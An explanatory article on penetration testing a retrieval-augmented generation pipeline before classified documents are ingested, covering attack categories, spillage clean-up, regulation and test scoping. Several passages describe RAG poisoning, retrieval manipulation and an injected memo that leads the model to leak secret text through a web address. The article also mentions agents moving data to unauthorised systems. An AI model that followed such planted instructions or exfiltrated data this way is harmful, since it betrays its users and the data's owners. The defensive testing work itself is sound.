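# Penetration testing a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline before classified documents are ingested

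## What is a RAG pipeline, and what does a penetration test of one examine?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a large language model answers questions using documents it was not trained on. Software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Organisations like RAG because they can add, correct or withdraw documents without any retraining, and because the answer can cite its source. The RAG pipeline is the chain of software between the source document and the answer.

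A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security as an adversary would. When a government plans to load classified documents into a RAG pipeline, the test has to cover every stage of the pipeline. Testers can run it on invented documents before any real ones are loaded.

### One document and one query

Suppose a department holds a SECRET report on a coastal radar station, and an analyst later asks when the station will be out of service for repairs. The pipeline processes the report and the question in separate phases, which Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) call offline indexing and online inference in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Indexing (the ingestion step) happens once per document, and inference happens each time someone asks a question.

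Ingestion starts with a parser, which opens the file and extracts plain text. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page. It may include white-on-white text, comments and file metadata, and it may omit a SECRET stamp in a scanned header.

A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the pipeline will later search. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) examined three popular frameworks for building RAG applications and listed typical settings of 1,000 characters per chunk, with a 200-character overlap that makes a sentence less likely to be left incomplete in both chunks. With these settings, a 5,000-character section yields about six chunks. Splitting can separate a paragraph from the classification marking that applies to it, so the software has to copy the marking onto every chunk.

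Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The small model that *Rag 'n Roll* gives as the default produces 384 numbers per chunk. The vector store, a database for searching embeddings, stores each embedding with the chunk's text and labels, so it holds a second, readable copy of the report.

When the analyst types her question, the same embedding model converts it too, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

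cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and c is a chunk's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In a toy example where each embedding has three numbers, the question is at (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. A chunk on the repair schedule is at (2, 3, 6), one on the radar's range at (6, 2, 3) and one on the canteen contract at (6, −3, 2), all of length 7. The repair chunk scores (2 + 6 + 12) / 21 = 0.95, the range chunk (6 + 4 + 6) / 21 = 0.76 and the canteen chunk (6 − 6 + 4) / 21 = 0.19. A retriever set to return two chunks picks repairs and range. Some stores measure straight-line distance instead, which gives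 the same ranking if all the embeddings have equal length. Neither calculation uses the classification level, so the range chunk would still come second if it were TOP SECRET, and only a separate check on its label could keep it out of the results.

The application next assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read. In the simplest design, it pastes the retrieved chunks (six by default in *Rag 'n Roll*) and the question into a template. The prompt has limited space, so ordering and truncation determine what evidence reaches the model. Palanisamy and colleagues regard this step as an underexplored point of attack. The model then generates an answer from one continuous stretch of text containing the developer's instructions, the chunks and the question. Finally, the application displays the answer, perhaps with links to sources, or passes it to another tool.

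Arrangements vary between products, but the following is typical.

| Stage | What it keeps | Account it runs under | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Extracted text, often in temporary files | Ingestion service, with read access to the source files | The file contains only what a reader would see |
| Chunking | Chunks with copied labels | Ingestion service | The document's label fits every passage |
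| Embedding | Possibly logs or cached text | Ingestion service for documents, the application for questions | Whoever runs the embedding service may see the text |
| Vector store | Embeddings, chunk text, labels | Database account with access to everything | The labels are right and the caller is entitled to ask |
| Retrieval | Query logs | The application's account, or the user's identity passed along | Close in meaning is the same as relevant |
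| Prompt assembly | Often a log of the full prompt | The application's account | The retriever returned only text this user may read |
| Generation | Conversation history | Model server, which has no clearance of its own | The text in the prompt is genuine |
| Output | Answers, citations, logs | The user's browser session, or a connected tool's account | The answer is safe to display or act on |

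The accounts column is the most important. The analyst logs in as herself, but the search may run under an account that can read every chunk in the store. Unless the application passes her identity along and something enforces her permissions, the database treats every query as coming from one user with full access.

According to *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), by the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, an operator cannot manage users' access rights to a model's training data. The operator can manage rights to the additional data that the model consults in production, as far as the storage tools allow. That is a good reason to keep sensitive documents in a store and out of training, but their protection then depends on the store and the retriever.

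### Classification, clearance and need to know

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 defines three levels of classified information by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). The United Kingdom also uses three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, but they don't correspond to the American levels. OFFICIAL covers most routine government business.

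A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to see material up to some level. British departments, for instance, require Security Check clearance for regular access to SECRET material and the more intrusive Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET. To read a particular document, a person must also have a need to know, meaning a duty that requires it, so a fisheries analyst with the right clearance still may not read the radar report.

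For a pipeline, clearance level and need to know are two different checks. Levels are ordered, so software can compare a chunk's level with the user's. Need to know can't be ranked this way because it depends on projects and postings. It changes when people change jobs, so the software needs a current list of who belongs to what. A retriever can get the clearance check right and still get need to know wrong on every query. A RAG pipeline also compiles information, and American rules allow a compilation of individually unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal something new.

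The United States treats sensitive unclassified material as a separate category from classified material and calls it controlled unclassified information. It includes personal records and law-enforcement files that the law protects even though they aren't national security secrets. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* lists the two kinds separately in its scope line. Britain instead uses OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking within its lowest classification tier. In both countries, approval to process such material doesn't extend to SECRET documents. A SECRET report on a system approved only for lower material is a spillage, even if nobody reads it.

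### Four places to attack

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where in the pipeline the attacker first acts. Testers can use these categories to see where attacks can begin.

- **Poisoning before retrieval** covers parsing through to storage. The attacker gets content into the collection, and it stays there to affect later queries and other users.
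- **Manipulation of retrieval** changes the query, the ranking or the retriever itself. One known method appends specially chosen tokens to a query so that it fetches false documents. Others implant a trigger in the retriever that pulls up the attacker's text.
- **Exploitation of retrieved context** happens at prompt assembly and generation, where retrieved text carries instructions that the model follows. The usual name for this is indirect prompt injection.
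- **Extraction of stored knowledge** uses queries to recover protected text, or to establish whether a certain document is in the store at all.

These categories describe where an attack enters the pipeline. A planted memo that carries instructions therefore counts as poisoning, although the harm occurs when the model reads it. Xu and colleagues record the damage separately, as a loss of integrity (wrong answers), availability (refusals or failures) or confidentiality (leaks). They exclude attacks that never touch the external documents, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

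A penetration test of a RAG pipeline also needs to cover ordinary security weaknesses. A weak administrator password or a stolen backup of the vector store can expose the ingested text without any attack on the embeddings. ANSSI treats a generative AI system as a standard business application first, with the same security baseline as any other.

### Penetration tests and their relatives

A vulnerability scan is automated. The *Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning* control in FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, calls for scanning tools that list software flaws and improper configurations. A scan would flag an unpatched database, but it would probably miss a retriever that ignores labels, because that software is running as written.

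Penetration testing goes further. The control text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* requires people with demonstrable skills, who try to duplicate what adversaries do within limits of time and resources. A red-team exercise is broader still. The *red team exercise* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. A red team trying to obtain the radar report might ignore the pipeline and telephone the records office. According to the control text on ATO Pathways, penetration testing can be done mainly in a laboratory, which suits a system that holds no real documents yet.

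A model safety evaluation, by contrast, tests whether a language model refuses requests that it ought to refuse. Developers publish many such results, but a buyer can't rely on a good one to show that a RAG pipeline is secure, because a model tested alone has no vector store to steal from and no retriever to return the wrong person's documents.

Retrieval changes the model's own behaviour. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for each question. Eight models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was still 7.9% when every retrieved paragraph was judged safe, so unsafe documents explain little of the increase. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because jailbreak prompts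 that worked on the models without retrieval failed once retrieved text surrounded them.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a newer experiment, narrows the finding by showing that the effect of harmless documents depends on the model. It gave documents directly to five open models so that the quality of the retriever could not affect the result. Harmless documents on the same topic as the question clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers in one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and slightly raised it in another. The other three stayed near or below their usual rates. Qwen was the third safest of the five without retrieval, but the least safe when a supplied document contained the harmful answer. The effect of harmless documents therefore cannot be predicted from a model's score without retrieval. Both experiments count dangerous advice, not leaks of protected text, and neither tests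 the strongest current models. They are evidence against assuming that a safety score from one setting applies in another, but they do not estimate how often a classified pipeline would leak.

Testing each component separately can overstate or understate the danger. De Stefano and colleagues took attacks that push a malicious document up the retriever's ranking and ran them through complete pipelines. Most succeeded around 40% of the time, or up to 60% counting answers that contained both the false and the correct information. A test of the retriever alone would have overstated the danger, since the model doesn't always repeat a highly ranked document.

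The opposite error, judging each component only on its own, is worse for classified material. For example, a contractor who can write only to an unclassified folder could plant a memo with hidden instructions. The parser extracts the text correctly, and the retriever returns the memo beside SECRET chunks that the analyst is entitled to read. The model follows the instructions and writes a secret detail into a web address. The browser fetches the address, leaking the detail even though every component worked as intended. Published attacks already combine stages. Xu and colleagues list PIDP-Attack, which pairs poisoned passages with an addition to the user's query. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one would.

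The findings of a penetration test go to an authorising official, who uses them as evidence when deciding whether to grant an authorisation to operate. NIST's *authorization to operate* entry defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the organisation, individuals and the nation. The official can also let the pipeline run on invented documents while withholding permission to load real ones.

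## Why test before any classified document enters?

Real documents are held back until after the test because ingestion is hard to undo. If testers find a flaw while the pipeline holds only invented documents, the department just has to repair it. If the same flaw is discovered after ingestion, the department must also work out which documents it exposed, who saw them and where each of the many copies is now.

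### How one report multiplies

Suppose the SECRET report on the coastal radar station has 40,000 characters. If each chunk has 1,000 characters and overlaps the next by 200, a new chunk starts every 800 characters, so the splitter produces 50. Together they contain 49,800 characters, about a quarter more than the report, because the overlaps repeat text. The embedding model adds 384 numbers per chunk, or 19,200 in all. These embeddings also count as copies, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct part of a text from its embedding.

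Routine administration creates more copies of the chunks. If the vector store runs on two servers with identical contents, and administrators take a full backup every night and keep each one for 30 days, then within a month the department holds 32 copies of every chunk, or 1,600 chunks from a report split into 50. Answering questions can create more. If 40 questions about the station each bring two of the report's chunks into the prompt, an application that logs full prompts writes another 80 chunks into its log, which may have its own backups and be open to more readers.

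No single command cleans all of this up, because each kind of copy needs different work.

| Copy | What clean-up takes |
|---|---|
| Extracted text in temporary files | Wiping the ingestion server's working folders, including leftovers from failed jobs |
| Chunk text and labels | Deleting every chunk that carries the report's identifier, then making the database reclaim the space |
| Embeddings and index files | Rebuilding the search index without the report |
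| Caches (recent results kept to save time) | Emptying the whole cache, unless each entry records its source documents |
| Query, prompt and answer logs | Finding the report's text, and paraphrases of it, without destroying the evidence of who saw it |
| Second servers and backups | Repeating the deletion on every server, and destroying each backup or guarding it until it expires |
| Answers that analysts saved or sent on | Tracing them person by person, and checking whether the pipeline has since ingested any of them |
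| Models retrained on the logs | Discarding the model and going back to an earlier version |

Deleting the original from the records system does not by itself remove copies of its content elsewhere. Some ingestion software watches the source folder and removes the matching chunks when a file disappears, but that works only if every chunk carries a stable identifier for its document. Even then, the software removes content only from the vector store, not from the logs, the backups or the briefing into which an analyst pasted an answer.

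Deleting an entry from the vector store takes more than one step. Many stores speed up searches with a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the embeddings closest to the question. Removing an entry immediately would break paths to other entries, so the software commonly marks it as deleted, leaves it out of the results, and removes it only when a later job rebuilds that part of the index. PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database that many teams extend to hold embeddings, handles deleted rows similarly. A deleted row stays in the database's files until a process called VACUUM reclaims the space, usually by marking it as reusable rather than overwriting it. If an analyst asks about the radar station and gets nothing back, the report's data may therefore still be in the store.

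Deletion works differently across products and versions, so it's worth testing. Testers can load a canary document (an invented one containing a unique string), delete it by the normal procedure, and then search the raw database files, logs and backups for the string. The embedding holds no readable text, so it needs a separate check. Testers can record its numbers before the deletion and search for the same sequence of bytes afterwards, although compression may disguise it. A department that does this before ingestion learns how long its clean-up takes and which copies it misses without having to find out during a real spillage.

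Retraining is the worst case because there is no dependable way to delete one report from a trained model. ANSSI notes that operators sometimes retrain a model on users' queries and the system's answers, and it considers a model as sensitive as the data that trained it. A pipeline that only retrieves documents avoids the problem, but later retraining the model on its own logs would bring it back. ANSSI therefore wants access rights reconsidered at every retraining.

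ANSSI recommends logging user queries, the processing applied to them, calls for additional data and the final responses, in enough detail to reconstruct an event. Investigators need that record to establish who saw the radar report, and if the department logged less, nobody could say how far a leak had gone. But the logs are also another store of classified text, so the department has to protect them as carefully as the documents, and the testers have to attack them as well.

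### When a copy becomes a spillage

NIST's explanation, reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools, describes a spill as information that someone sends to a system believing it has a certain classification level, and that later turns out to have a higher one. A bug in a pipeline approved for SECRET therefore doesn't by itself make the SECRET text there a spillage. A spillage could occur if the application forwarded a prompt log containing text from a SECRET report to an unclassified monitoring service, or if the report had a TOP SECRET annex that nobody noticed. If the retriever shows the report to a fisheries analyst with no need to know, the report is still on an approved system, but it has reached someone who shouldn't see it.

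In the first days after someone discovers a serious flaw, the department may not know which of these has happened. Until it knows, it has to treat every copy as suspect.

NIST's control on spillage, numbered IR-9, sets out the response. The current text, which appears in FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)*, requires an organisation to do the following:

1. Assign people to be responsible for the response.
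2. Identify the specific information involved. For the radar report, this means 50 chunks, their embeddings and an unknown number of log entries.
3. Alert the right people by a channel that had no part in the spill, so neither the pipeline's own chat window nor a mail system that carried the log will do.
4. Isolate the contaminated system or component.
5. Eradicate the information from it.
6. Look for other systems that the information may have contaminated since.
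7. Take any additional actions that the organisation has defined for itself.

Isolation is disruptive in a RAG pipeline because documents share an index. The 50 chunks sit among those of thousands of unrelated reports, so taking the index offline makes all of them unavailable to everyone. Extensions to the control cover procedures that let people keep working during the clean-up, training in spill response, and measures for staff who saw material beyond their authorisation. According to guidance in a Canadian version of the control, on myctrl.tools' *IR-9(3) Information Spillage Response*, corrective action may be very time-consuming and staff may have no access to the system meanwhile.

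After a failed test on invented documents, by contrast, the team can wipe the store and rebuild it. Nobody needs a debriefing, and investigators don't have to preserve a log for a damage assessment, although the testers will want to keep their own records of the attack.

### What official bodies require

CA-8, the American control on penetration testing, does not specify whether to test before documents are loaded. Its current text, which FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* reproduces, is a single sentence with two blanks, one for how often the organisation will conduct penetration tests and one for the systems it will test. A department could write "annually" in the first blank, load its documents in January and test in December. Another control, CA-2, requires the authorising official or a representative to approve the plan for assessing a system's security controls before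 the assessment begins, and requires assessors to determine whether those controls work as intended. The official can therefore insist on a test before ingestion, but CA-8 does not require one.

Who has to follow these controls depends on the system. They come from NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), a catalogue that is voluntary for organisations outside government. For US systems that handle classified information, CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) sets minimum standards for choosing controls from the NIST catalogue. It applies to all federal departments and agencies, and each department may add to the minimum. The US military also sorts cloud systems by Impact Level, where Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 covers classified information up to SECRET. myctrl.tools' *IR-9 Information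 Spillage Response* lists the spillage control for Levels 4 to 6.

FedRAMP's own rules apply only to companies that want to obtain or keep a FedRAMP certification for a cloud service. The consolidated rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June become compulsory in stages from January 2027. Certification is useful evidence about a supplier, but it covers only unclassified use.

France's guidance comes closer to naming the moment. ANSSI recommends a security audit by specialists in AI systems before deployment to production (recommendation R23). The audit can combine ordinary penetration tests of the web servers, databases and connecting software, security tests of any code the team wrote itself, automated attacks on the model, and manual attempts at more elaborate attacks. Several of the guide's other recommendations make such an audit easier to carry out early:

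- R7 asks the project to map, at the design stage, every data set in every phase, including the vector store and users' queries and answers. That map is most of the copy inventory above.
- R8 asks the team to settle need to know during design, by deciding which data goes into training and which goes into the store.
- R12 asks for separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own networks, servers, storage and accounts.

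With separate environments, auditors can attack a full copy of the pipeline in a place that real documents never enter. R23 puts the audit before production, which in the guide is the phase in which users can reach the system. A team could therefore load real documents into the production store, keep users out, run the audit, and still be following R23. But the temporary files, chunks, embeddings and backups would exist before the audit began. For classified material, the sensible reading is the stricter one, that the audit comes before the documents are loaded.

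The guide is advisory. ANSSI offers its recommendations "as is" and asks IT and security managers to check them against their own systems before applying them. It also co-signed the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in November 2023. These voluntary guidelines advise releasing a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming.

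More recent American guidance deals with what can go wrong during the testing itself. In October 2026 the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, joined NIST's AI centre and other bodies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train and evaluate "super intelligence". (A presidential order of September 2026 made that the official American term for AI, as ExecutiveGov explains in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.) NSA (2026) covers incidents in which an AI agent, a model that can act by itself, does something significant that its user didn't intend, such as moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system. The agencies "strongly encourage" the practices but don't mandate them. The practices matter less for a pipeline that only displays answers than for one connected to other tools. For a connected pipeline, they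 add a reason to begin with invented documents, because an agent that misbehaves during the test then has no real documents to leak.

### The push to deploy

Officials have to make these choices while their governments are hurrying to deploy AI. In May 2026 US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency set up a joint task force to speed up the deployment of commercial AI models on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people. The immediate trigger was the arrival of models that find software vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers. The same task force is also responsible for assessing how to deploy the models safely.

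That month the Pentagon also signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put advanced models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). The department uses Level 7 for networks above SECRET. In June, a national security directive required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their personnel quickly, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

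GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, is a separate programme with a lower classification limit. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified information (Level 5). An official told Vincent the department was moving "at wartime speed". *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the portal has had more than 1.7 million users and that the Navy ordered its organisations to move to it by the end of April. Navy guidance still forbids putting personal or health information into it.

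In July, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, relayed a Defense One report that GenAI.mil already hosted tools at Levels 6 and 7. The seven companies named in the report were all parties to the May agreements for classified networks, so it may have confused the two programmes. The August coverage, which is later and more specific, puts the portal at Level 5. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in the same article that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

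The pressure applies to documents as well as models. At a conference in October, Stanley's deputy Andrew Mapes described the expectation from the top as "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data". MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) adds that his office's data programme already draws on 800 sources, and that GenAI.mil is partly meant to bring models to repositories that staff couldn't search effectively before. Connecting a model to an old repository is a task for RAG. The access rules for those repositories assumed that a person would have to know where to look, and a retriever removes that obstacle for everyone it serves, including people who were never supposed to look there.

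### Objections to waiting

A test on invented documents can miss failures that only real ones would cause. Real collections contain crooked scans, misspelt code names and markings from agencies that no longer exist, and whoever writes the synthetic corpus won't think of all of them. It is even harder to imitate the sensitive inferences that a system could draw by combining real documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly controlled. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. This is the kind of case that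 the American rule on compilations covers. Testers can plant a few such combinations in a synthetic corpus, but not the ones that nobody has noticed in the real files.

The objection is correct, and the evidence doesn't show how many failures fall into this gap, but the first test still shouldn't use real documents. Many of the most damaging flaws don't depend on a document's subject. A splitter that drops the marking from a real chunk will also drop it from an invented one, and a search account that ignores the analyst's identity will return a made-up TOP SECRET memo as readily as a real one. Real documents would also create a new exposure. NIST's discussion of CA-8, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, warns that a penetration test may reveal protected information to the testers. Every tester would need clearance and a need to know for anything they might extract, which is difficult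 to arrange before the test has shown what that is. It is better to find the mechanical faults first with invented documents, then watch for the rest while loading real ones in small batches.

Another valid objection is that passing a single test before ingestion is weak evidence that the system is still secure months later. GenAI.mil launched with one supplier's models and had three suppliers' models nine months later, and swapping the model changes how a pipeline responds to the same retrieved text. Permissions drift as people change posts. New documents arrive daily, and any of them could carry hidden instructions.

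NIST's catalogue addresses stale test results through continuous monitoring (control CA-7), which requires the organisation to choose security metrics, set how often it will check them, keep reassessing its controls and report the results. ANSSI suggests reviewing an AI tool's access rights regularly, for instance every month, in case a product update has changed what users can reach. Tests should be repeated because their results go stale, but later checks don't replace the first test, which is the only one the department can fail without putting a real document at risk.

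The strongest objection to testing first is delay, since useful tools sit idle while testers work. The Pentagon told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, according to Military Times. The traditional process takes six to nine months and a much larger staff. MeriTalk reports another Army claim, that an AI agent cut a cyber-defence task from 100 hours to 15. Both figures come from the users themselves, who chose which successes to report. The work was unclassified, and nobody independent seems to have checked the figures. Even if the time savings were half as large, a commander would find them hard to give up. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in October that fear shouldn't keep the service from fully embracing the technology, because adversaries will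 use it regardless (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

A rough calculation helps to show what the disagreement is about. Let D be the weeks of use that the test costs. Let p be the chance that the pipeline has a flaw bad enough to force a clean-up, q the chance that the test finds it, and C the extra cost, also in weeks of use, of leaving it in place until after ingestion. Testing first is worthwhile when

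p × q × C > D

If the test takes six weeks, the chance p of a serious flaw is 0.5 and the test would catch it 60% of the time, then C has to exceed 6 / (0.5 × 0.6) = 20 weeks for the test to be worthwhile. These inputs are invented, and an official would have to estimate them for the actual pipeline. Someone who thinks p is tiny, because the supplier is good and the network is closed, will reasonably conclude that the test isn't worth the time.

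Two features of classified pipelines weaken the argument from delay. First, C includes disclosure as well as downtime, and a foreign service that has read the radar station's repair schedule will still know it after the department wipes every server. Second, C grows with the size and sensitivity of the planned collection, while D hardly grows, because attacking the retriever takes about as long whether the store will later hold 500 reports or five million.

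The department can also shrink D. The test delays only the loading of classified documents, so people can use the same software on lower-risk material in the meantime. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers policy questions from a curated set of approved procedures, and MeriTalk reports that it took less than three months to develop. Paperwork also accounts for some of the wait. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents on the compliance documents for its authorisations, which could save time without shortening the tests. For an urgent operation, an authorising official could openly accept the risk and limit it by loading only the documents the operation needs and admitting only users entitled to read all of them. This removes the danger of users seeing documents they aren't entitled to read, but does nothing about a planted file or a leaking log.

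The Pentagon's own practice suggests that it can test AI systems and still move quickly. A former official cited by Military Times says that preparing a model for GenAI.mil requires security testing involving the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. ChatGPT joined the portal only "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was for unclassified work. If a two-month test had delayed the XVIII Airborne Corps, its exercise order would have taken about 15 weeks in total, still well short of the traditional six months.

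## How is the test scoped, staffed and run?

Much of the work comes before the first attack. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit group of security practitioners, starts with setting objectives and scope, then understanding the system and identifying threats.

### The boundary and the data-flow map

The team starts by mapping every component that handles a document, a question or an answer, and every connection between them. According to ANSSI, the map should include third-party libraries, data sources and connected applications, and identify the parts that process the organisation's own data. For each connection, the team also notes which account carries the data and who operates the system at the far end.

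Mapping where the pipeline sends data can reveal a security problem before testers attempt any attack. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a 2024 audit of an open-source RAG chatbot, traces the path of each document. The vector database sends the text to OpenAI, which returns the embeddings, and the application later sends the retrieved documents to another company, Cohere, to be ranked again. This is harmless for public software manuals, but a ministry that copied the design would send its whole classified collection to one outside company and the most relevant passages to another.

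*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) links eleven numbered risks to the components of a generic pipeline, and a team can check its own map against this one. The first risk, R0, covers vulnerabilities not yet known, so a test that covers every other item on the list can still miss something.

The map also sets the boundary of the test, which must include the folders that feed the pipeline, the directory of project members, the log servers, the backups and the channel through which suppliers deliver updates. The owner may want to exclude a critical component for fear of breaking it. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the British National Cyber Security Centre's rules for approved testing companies, then requires the testers to assess that component some other way, for example by comparing its version and patch numbers with known vulnerabilities. Without an agreed map,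 nobody notices that the backup server went untested, and the authorising official may take its absence from the report as a sign that it is secure.

### Four attackers

Suppose a Ministry of Maritime Security wants a RAG pipeline for documents classified CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Some documents are also restricted to a compartment, a group of people with a need to know about one subject. LANTERN covers coastal radar, and MERIDIAN covers sea-border talks with neighbouring states. To read a SECRET LANTERN report, a person must have SECRET clearance or higher and belong to LANTERN.

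The team defines four attackers by the access they start with.

| Attacker | At the ministry | Starting access | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | Contractor who services radar sets | Can submit files to a CONFIDENTIAL folder that the pipeline reads, but has no account | Change the answers, or get text sent out |
| Ordinary user | Fisheries officer cleared to CONFIDENTIAL, in neither compartment | A normal account | Read SECRET and TOP SECRET text |
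| Cleared user without need to know | Negotiator cleared to TOP SECRET, in MERIDIAN only | A normal account with the highest clearance | Read LANTERN documents |
| Administrator or supplier | Database administrator, or the firm that supplies the embedding software | Service accounts, backups, logs or software updates | Copy the whole store, or plant a weakness |

An attacker's starting access is separate from their skill and money. ANSSI's *Prestataires d'audit de la sécurité des systèmes d'information* (2024), the French rules for security auditors, distinguishes strategic threats (run or paid for by a state), systemic threats (mostly organised crime) and isolated people or activists with few resources. A foreign intelligence service might recruit the contractor, while a curious fisheries officer might act alone. For a classified collection, the testers should assume that a state could be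 behind any of the four.

The French rules require a written scoping note that names the attacker profiles, and the British rules require the testing company and the customer to agree on the threats during scoping. Without this step, the testers can easily spend all their time acting as an ordinary user, which requires only a browser, and never try submitting a document.

### How much the testers should know

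The French rules define three modes of penetration test. In a black-box test, the testers start with only network addresses or domain names. In a grey-box test, they get some information about the design and the privileges of legitimate users who might attack the system. In a white-box test, they also get as much further information as possible, including source code and configuration.

Giving the testers documentation makes up for some of the time they lack, because a test lasts weeks and a foreign service can keep trying for years. Suppliers and administrators already have this inside knowledge. The argument for a black-box test is that it is more realistic, since testers who have read the source code may find flaws that no outsider would, which makes the system look worse than it is. But a black-box test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the testers may have run out of time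 while working out which embedding model the ministry uses.

The main test of this pipeline should be white-box. Alongside it, one tester can spend a few days on black-box work to check whether the ministry's monitoring detects an attacker with no inside knowledge. ANSSI recommends always combining a penetration test with audits of the architecture and configuration, and of the source code if needed. Britain's NCSC expects the customer to give testers its security procedures and architecture documents, but still lets them simulate attackers who lack those documents.

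### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement give the testers permission to carry out the plan. ANSSI recommends a form, signed by the organisation under test, that lists the targets, the addresses the attacks will come from, the dates and times, and how long the permission lasts. Testers also need written consent before they exploit anything that could crash the system. The contract must state that the customer controls everything in scope or has the consent of whoever does. This matters for a RAG pipeline with a hosted model, because the ministry can't authorise an attack on its supplier's servers.

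A RAG pipeline needs some extra rules:

- Testers may plant documents only in the test copy's source folders, and must keep a register of every one.
- The team restores a clean index after each poisoning test, or the planted text will affect the next result.
- Anyone who comes across a real classified document stops, touches nothing further and reports it through the ministry's spillage procedure.
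- Named people on both sides can halt the test at any hour.

NCSC adds that the testing company and the customer must stay in contact throughout, and that the only sensitive data testers may remove from the customer's network is what will go into the report. Without written rules, testers can be too cautious to try the most important attacks, or careless enough to break someone else's system.

### Who may test

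The people who built the pipeline shouldn't test it. They know how it is supposed to behave, so they tend to try what they already thought of, and a bad result reflects on them. France requires testing firms to prove that their organisation and finances don't compromise their impartiality. An in-house audit team can also qualify under the same requirements. ANSSI recommends hiring different companies to audit and to advise on security, so that neither reviews its own advice.

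ANSSI suggests using firms qualified under the French scheme, PASSI, for audits of generative AI systems. The lower of its two levels suits threats from criminals, activists and lone individuals, while ANSSI recommends the higher for strategic threats. At the higher level, every auditor must hold an individual certificate of competence, and the firm must have a computer system approved for *Diffusion Restreinte*, a French marking for sensitive information below the classified levels. Audits of systems that process French, EU or NATO classified information must meet further requirements. Qualification does not include a security clearance, so the customer must still check separately that the firm and its staff may see classified material.

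Britain's CHECK scheme serves government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. Team leaders must hold a Principal-level professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, and team members must hold one at Practitioner level. Everyone needs at least Security Check clearance, and the customer can require more. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) makes the customer responsible for confirming that the clearances are valid.

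Clearance matters even though the test documents are invented, because the testers will see how a future TOP SECRET system works and where it fails. The ministry could choose testers cleared to the highest classification the pipeline will hold, though a specialist who only attacks a commercial parser on a separate machine may need a lower clearance.

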